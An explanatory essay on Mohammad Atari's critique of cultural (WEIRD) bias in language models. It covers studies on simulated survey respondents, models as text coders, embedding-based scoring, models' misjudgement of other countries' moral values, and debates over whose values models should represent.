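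This is a good answer to the variance objection, but it depends on a survey that real people in each country have already completed. Researchers could use it to estimate how Ghanaians might answer some further questions, but it couldn't have replaced the original interviews. The team also doesn't claim to predict individuals.

The old pattern seems to persist where no such data exist. *Beyond WEIRD* (2025) compared GPT-4's simulated respondents with people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on questions about sustainability, financial literacy and women's employment. The simulated answers were reasonably close to the human ones on average in all three countries, but tended to correlate less well with them in the two Gulf states.

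Hullman and colleagues recommend using a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. In the simplest version, if the simulated average is 4.2 and the model overshoots by 0.5 on the questions that real people also answered, the corrected estimate is 3.7. This method gives valid results under stated assumptions and can make a study cheaper, though the savings depend on how well the model matches people's answers. They consider uncorrected simulation suitable for exploring ideas but not for confirming them.

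### How to code a text

Abdurahman and colleagues also tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) as a coder on 2,983 social media posts that trained raters had labelled for moral content. The task was to decide whether each post used moral language and, if so, what kind. They compared ChatGPT with LIWC, a standard word-count dictionary, and BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018.

| Tool | Preparation for the task | F1 score |
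|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None (zero-shot) | 0.22 |
| LIWC dictionary | None | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT | A few examples in the prompt (few-shot) | 0.32 |
| BERT | Further training on labelled posts (fine-tuned) | 0.48 |
| ChatGPT | Further training on the same posts (fine-tuned) | 0.53 |

ChatGPT came last without fine-tuning and first with it. Fine-tuning raised its score by 0.31, while the two fine-tuned models differed by only 0.05, so the method mattered much more than the choice of model in this test.

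ChatGPT's main error was labelling too many posts as moral. Its odds of calling a post moral were more than ten times those of the human raters, so its low zero-shot score doesn't show that it couldn't recognize moral language. The fine-tuned models were trained on other labelled posts, so they could learn which posts raters consider moral. Even trained raters often disagree on this task, and earlier classifiers had typically scored 0.50 or less.

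Rathje and colleagues found the same weakness. On Reddit comments, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.53 for care but only 0.19 for purity and 0.17 for proportionality, even though its accuracy was about 90% or higher for every foundation. Researchers prefer F1 here because if 3 comments in 100 concern purity, a program that never detects purity is right 97% of the time but has an F1 of 0.

The two teams disagree about how flexible fine-tuned models are. When Rathje and colleagues took a BERT model trained on posts from one site and tested it on posts from another, GPT beat it on several foundations. They concluded that fine-tuned models don't generalize well to new sources of text. Abdurahman and colleagues pointed out that, in the same comparison, BERT still had the better average and beat GPT-4 Turbo on three foundations out of four. Both descriptions are accurate, but four foundations are too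 few to settle the general question.

They also reached different conclusions about reliability, partly because they tested different things. Rathje and colleagues ran the same prompts a day apart and got nearly identical labels, and translating one prompt into Indonesian changed little. But labels that stay the same when a prompt is repeated can still depend heavily on its wording. When Abdurahman and colleagues changed the order in which their prompt defined the moral foundations, ChatGPT became 56% less likely to label a post as care and 164% more likely to label it as purity.

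All these scores come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they don't show how well a model from 2026 would do with no examples. A researcher can find out by labelling a few hundred texts by hand and comparing those labels with the model's.

### Scoring texts against a questionnaire

Atari's own alternative is Contextualized Construct Representation (CCR), which he developed with Ali Omrani and Morteza Dehghani in 2023. It scores a text by how similar it is to the items of a validated questionnaire. A small language model turns each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same to the text. The researcher then calculates the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated:

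cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the MFQ-2 item about chastity being an important virtue has the embedding (4, 3), and the sentence "She was proud to have waited until marriage" has (3, 4). Their similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. If "The train leaves at nine" has (−3, 4), its similarity to the item is 0. A sentence's purity score is its average similarity to all the purity items. A dictionary search for the word "chastity" would find neither sentence.

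Abdurahman and colleagues used CCR and ChatGPT to infer people's values and attitudes from their essays. CCR did much better when ChatGPT estimated each overall score directly. When ChatGPT instead predicted the writer's answer to each questionnaire item and the team averaged the predictions, the two did about equally well on essays about everyday life, though the estimate is so imprecise that either could still be much better. ChatGPT's improvement again suggests that its weaker results had more to do with how it was used than with the model itself.

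One weakness of CCR is that it may place a sentence that mocks chastity close to an item that praises it, because the two share a topic. In *From prediction to measurement*, a 2026 draft, Plank, Zlomuzica and colleagues add that CCR may give texts higher scores for sounding like a questionnaire and may miss slang, such as "sewer slide" for suicide. Even so, it measured depression reasonably well in their three sets of texts, which included clinical records and social media posts. In *Neural text embeddings in psychological research* (2025), Teitelbaum and Simchon recommend CCR mainly for texts that resemble the questionnaire in content, such as essays on a related question.

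CCR can also be used to study people who can no longer answer a survey. *Surveying the Dead Minds* (Chen, Li and colleagues, including Atari, 2024) applied it to the writings of 11th-century Chinese officials, after replacing modern questionnaire items with similar quotations in classical Chinese. Among 56 officials, those whose writings scored higher on traditionalism tended to give less support to the reforms of the statesman Wang Anshi, according to historical records of their positions (a correlation of −0.44).

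### The uses Atari accepts

In *Perils and opportunities*, Atari and his co-authors welcome research on language models themselves, and they accept models as coders if researchers first check them against human labels for the task at hand. They also see promise in using simulated people to supplement human samples, again with checks. They prefer open models because a researcher can keep the exact version used, while companies often retire their models within a year. In their coding test, a small open model, LLaMA, did as well as zero-shot ChatGPT (0.23 against 0.22).

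They even accept zero-shot coding where labelled data are scarce, as with understudied populations. Their position here is close to that of Rathje and colleagues, but it is in tension with their own main warning, because a Western lean is most likely and hardest to detect with such populations. Their advice to label a small sample by hand therefore matters most for these populations.

They firmly reject replacing human participants with language models, but keeping models out of human samples is now difficult. In Nature's *Will AI ruin the social sciences — or revolutionize them?* (2026), the psychologist Raluca Rilla describes a survey volunteer who wrote, "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do." She and her colleagues estimate that up to 45% of the responses they receive to such surveys are now pasted from language models, though some participants may only have been polishing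 their wording.

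## Whose values should a model represent?

AI developers often say they want to align their systems with human values, so that the systems act in ways people would endorse. Atari's complaint that psychologists draw conclusions about "humans" from American undergraduates applies to this goal too, because developers can't align a model with "humans" by having it learn from a similarly narrow group.

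### Atari's argument about alignment

Societies disagree about obedience, sex, religion and much else, so "human values" doesn't name a single set. Even a rule as simple as "avoid harm" requires someone to decide what harm is. Most training text comes from WEIRD societies, and Atari suspects that most human raters do too. A company that trains a model to satisfy its raters and calls it aligned with humans has therefore adopted some people's values without saying so. The premise about raters is the weakest part of this argument, because companies disclose so little about them.

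Atari and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem, since more text from the same sources would carry the same bias. They also doubted that developers could reliably fix it by diversifying a model afterwards, because "diversity" means different things in different places. In some nations it suggests race and ethnicity, while in more homogeneous ones it may have more to do with urban and rural differences. This is a good warning against applying American categories everywhere, but it doesn't show that later changes must fail, because a developer could ask people in each country which divisions matter there.

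In 2026 Atari told IT Brief that people working on AI should "be allergic to the term human" and compare models with particular populations instead. An engineer would then say that a model's answers resemble those of people in Western liberal democracies, a claim others can check.

Atari has said much less about what models should be like than about what they are like and how to describe them. "Which Humans?" calls for AI that can "fully represent (and appreciate) human diversity", and for more varied training data and raters. But "represent" could mean that a model can accurately describe what Egyptians think about chastity, that it advises Egyptians according to those views, or that its default answers are an average of everyone's. An average might match nobody's values, and advice that fits a local norm might harm the person who asks for it. The paper doesn't specify which meaning applies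 or what a model should do when values conflict.

### How models misjudge other societies' morals

Knowing what people value is the least controversial of these aims, and Atari's team has tested directly whether models know this. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked whether models misjudge other cultures the way liberals and conservatives misjudge each other. Aliah Zewail, a graduate student in Atari's department, led the study, and Atari was the corresponding author.

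Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the team asked several versions of GPT, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer the MFQ-2, Atari's questionnaire on six moral values. They asked each question ten times and collected 103,680 estimates in all. They compared these with answers from 90,802 people in the same countries, weighted to match each country's population by age and sex. They also ran similar tests on Meta's LLaMA models and Google's Gemini Pro.

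The models overestimated the overall moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and authority in Western nations, and they underestimated equality and purity in most nations, especially less Western ones. Zewail says in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* that models portray less WEIRD nations as "less morally concerned than they actually are".

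To measure the total error for a country, the team used the Euclidean distance between the model's six estimates and the six human averages:

d = √ Σ (m_i − h_i)²

Here m_i is the model's estimate for value i and h_i is the human average. An invented country shows how it works:

| Value | People | Model | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.2 | 4.3 | +0.1 | 0.01 |
| Equality | 3.7 | 3.2 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
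| Proportionality | 4.0 | 3.9 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| Loyalty | 4.1 | 3.8 | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| Authority | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Purity | 4.0 | 3.2 | −0.8 | 0.64 |

The squares add up to 1.00, so the distance is 1.0. Purity accounts for 64% of that sum because squaring gives large errors extra weight. Squaring also removes the signs, so the distance shows how large a model's errors about a country are, but not their direction. The separate differences show whether each estimate was too high or too low. In the real data, the distances were largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa.

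Zewail and colleagues then checked whether the use of English explained the errors. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. The team found the same pattern across 63 countries and 29 languages when they used a different theory, Morality-as-Cooperation, which describes morality as seven ways of cooperating, including helping family, returning favours and being brave.

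These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on English or on Moral Foundations Theory. They don't show whether "stereotyping" is the right word for it. In Atari's earlier data, moral scores tended to rise with cultural distance from the United States. A model that gave every country a care score of 4.1 would therefore overestimate New Zealand (3.84) and underestimate Egypt (4.38), even though it treated them identically. Japan could help show whether a model ignores national differences or underrates non-Western morality. Because its people gave unusually low scores, the first error should lead a model to overestimate them and the second to underestimate them.

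The human data have limits too. Some of the gap may come from how people use rating scales, since a model that underpredicts how often Nigerians choose "5" will underestimate their scores however accurately it represents their morals. The main sample also came from the Internet, and weighting by age and sex doesn't correct for education. Hedrih (2026), in *Why relying on university students skews global psychological research*, describes a study of 95 countries in which higher education, but not wealth, made people culturally more similar to Western nations. If the online participants were unusually educated, the models may be even further from the rest of the population than the main sample suggests.

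The errors matter most for a model meant to adapt to its user's culture. Suppose a woman in Morocco asks a chatbot whether to move away from her parents for a job. If the chatbot underestimates how much people around her value loyalty, it may give her American advice while presenting it as suited to Morocco. She would have less reason to question that advice than if the chatbot had not claimed it suited her culture. Atari advises readers to take such claims "with a grain of salt". The three named GPT models are now old, so newer ones may make smaller errors, but a developer would need to measure those errors before relying on this kind of adaptation.

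### Other moral tests of models

Other researchers have used the MFQ-2 to study the answers models give for themselves. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave it to ten American and ten Chinese models, along with 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce are justifiable. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, even though the Chinese government requires the country's models to promote socialist values. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese people by an average of 0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was from China also reduced the gap only slightly.

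Care accounted for about a third of the difference on the MFQ-2, more than any other value. The models and the Americans rated care above the other values, while Chinese participants rated it about average. Haslett and colleagues suggest that training models to be "harmless" pushes them toward high care ratings. That would support Atari's point that avoiding harm is not a culturally neutral goal. It would also fit Zewail's finding that models overestimate care in the West, though neither team tested the effect of this training.

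Haslett and colleagues also discuss a study by Meltem Aksoy, who gave the MFQ-2 to models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral in eight languages. The models rated care, loyalty and purity higher in Western languages than in Eastern ones such as Chinese and Japanese. Haslett's team take this as evidence that changing the language doesn't give a model the values of that language's speakers. That may be right in general, but Japanese people gave some of the lowest scores in Atari's data, so the models' lower ratings in Japanese were a shift in the right direction.

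Models haven't always had the same moral profile. *AI Psychometrics* gave the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire to earlier models and found that they emphasized authority, loyalty and purity more than politically moderate Americans did. This makes it harder to attribute a model's morals to English-language text alone, since models trained on similar text can answer differently.

### The human rights objection

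Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) present the strongest challenge to the idea that models should become less WEIRD in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*. They gave World Values Survey questions to five models and used three AI assessors to check whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or a regional charter. An answer counted as a violation if at least two assessors classified it as one. GPT-3.5 was the most WEIRD model overall. BLOOM, which was trained on 46 languages, and Alibaba's Qwen were the least WEIRD.

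Their main claim is that the less WEIRD models were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. The table gives the percentage of each model's answers that the assessors flagged:

| Charter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 13.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| ASEAN (Southeast Asia) | 16.7 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| Arab Charter | 13.0 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 12.3 | 15.4 |
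| African Charter | 15.3 | 13.1 | 16.2 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

The regional charters matter to the argument because nobody can dismiss them as simply Western. But BLOOM and Qwen both do worse by 2 to 4 percentage points only when compared with GPT-4, and only on the Universal Declaration and the African Charter. GPT-3.5 does worse than BLOOM on all three regional charters, though narrowly on the African one.

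Culture is therefore a poor explanation for the gap. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about equally WEIRD, yet GPT-3.5 had 2.0 to 3.2 points more violations on every charter. Better safety training could plausibly explain GPT-4's lead, and so could its better understanding of the questions. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare versions of one model that differed only in safety training, so their data can't separate these causes.

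The AI assessors add further doubt. They were GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, so three of the five models helped judge their own answers. They agreed with the final human judgment in 91% of 150 sampled cases. Their mistakes were mostly in cases where people also disagreed, often about gender and discrimination. The models' answers are most likely to differ on these issues, so unlike random errors, these mistakes may affect some models more than others.

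Some flagged answers were factual claims, not endorsements. When asked how often opposition candidates "are prevented from running" in the country's elections, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", which is true in some countries. The assessors counted this answer as a violation of political rights.

The way the models answer multiple-choice questions may also affect the results. In five of the paper's seven examples of violations, the model had answered "agree". A model that tends to agree with any statement would produce violations whatever its values. Zhou and colleagues used the same prompt wording throughout, but Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgments.

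The comparison between models is thus weak evidence that reducing WEIRD bias makes a model less respectful of rights. The human survey answers support the objection much better. In the survey, 91% of New Zealanders said it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. A model that expressed the most common view in Tajikistan would say that wife-beating is sometimes justified. Anyone who wants models to express every society's values has to accept that answer or explain why this case is an exception, and Atari does neither when he calls for diversity.

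### Broader data, adaptation or a floor of rights

Atari's preferred remedy is to train models on text and feedback from a wider range of people. Zhou's data on BLOOM are somewhat encouraging. The link between a country's WEIRDness and its distance from the model was about a quarter weaker for BLOOM than for GPT-3.5 (a slope of −0.66 against −0.91, where 0 would mean no bias). But BLOOM differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and it still matched WEIRD countries best.

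The results for the Chinese models suggest that developing a model in another country isn't enough to change its values. Haslett and colleagues suspect that these models learned American values from English text, from training methods designed in the United States and perhaps from the output of American models. Where a model is developed may matter more for politics, perhaps because developers have stronger reasons to control what it says about politicians than what it says about divorce. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found that how favourably they did so varied with the developer's region and the language of the prompt.

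Choices within a company can matter more than its location. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) describes a test by *The Economist* of 25 models on the World Values Survey, in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 gave very similar answers, while R1 and a later DeepSeek model were far apart. This makes later training a promising place to intervene, but none of these studies changed only the raters, so they give no direct evidence that more diverse raters would help. Such raters would also be expensive to recruit, and the company would still have to decide what to do when raters in Lagos and Stockholm disagree.

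Adapting to each user avoids having to choose one set of values for everyone. But it requires accurate information about the user's values, and both Zewail's results and the mixed record of cultural prompts suggest that models often lack it. Supplying real data may work better. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* covered 125 countries and found that the models' accuracy depended almost entirely on a single figure supplied in the prompt. However, someone has to survey the people concerned and keep the results up to date.

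Even perfect national data would describe the average citizen, who may have little in common with the user. On the MFQ-2, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. A chatbot that infers a user's morals from their nationality will therefore often be wrong, and asking about the user's own priorities would usually be safer. Asking would also help people who disagree with their society, such as a woman in Tajikistan who thinks her husband has no right to hit her.

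A third approach is to use shared human rights as a minimum standard and let models adapt beyond it. Zhou and colleagues suggest doing this with Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles. They expect it to solve only part of the problem, and they didn't test it. The regional charters make such a standard easier to defend, because they share principles such as dignity and equality with the Universal Declaration. But their emphasis differs. The African Charter, for example, gives more weight to collective rights, and the ASEAN and Arab ones give more to state sovereignty, so someone still has to decide which version a model follows.

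There is also evidence of moral agreement outside legal documents. *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which students from 41 cultural groups ranked beings and things by how much moral concern they deserve. They agreed on most of the ranking, with family at the top and murderers at the bottom. Because the participants were students, the study may overstate agreement among people in general. And only 21 of the 41 groups placed both foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests, although protecting outsiders and dissenters is one of the main purposes of human rights.

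A floor would rule out advice that condones wife-beating, but it is less clear how a floor should apply to many other disputes. In Haslett's study, Chinese participants considered corporal punishment more justifiable than Americans and the models did. A developer could treat corporal punishment as a violation of a child's rights or as a matter on which families may differ. Either choice favors some people's values over others', and Atari's argument implies that the developer should at least say whose values it favors.
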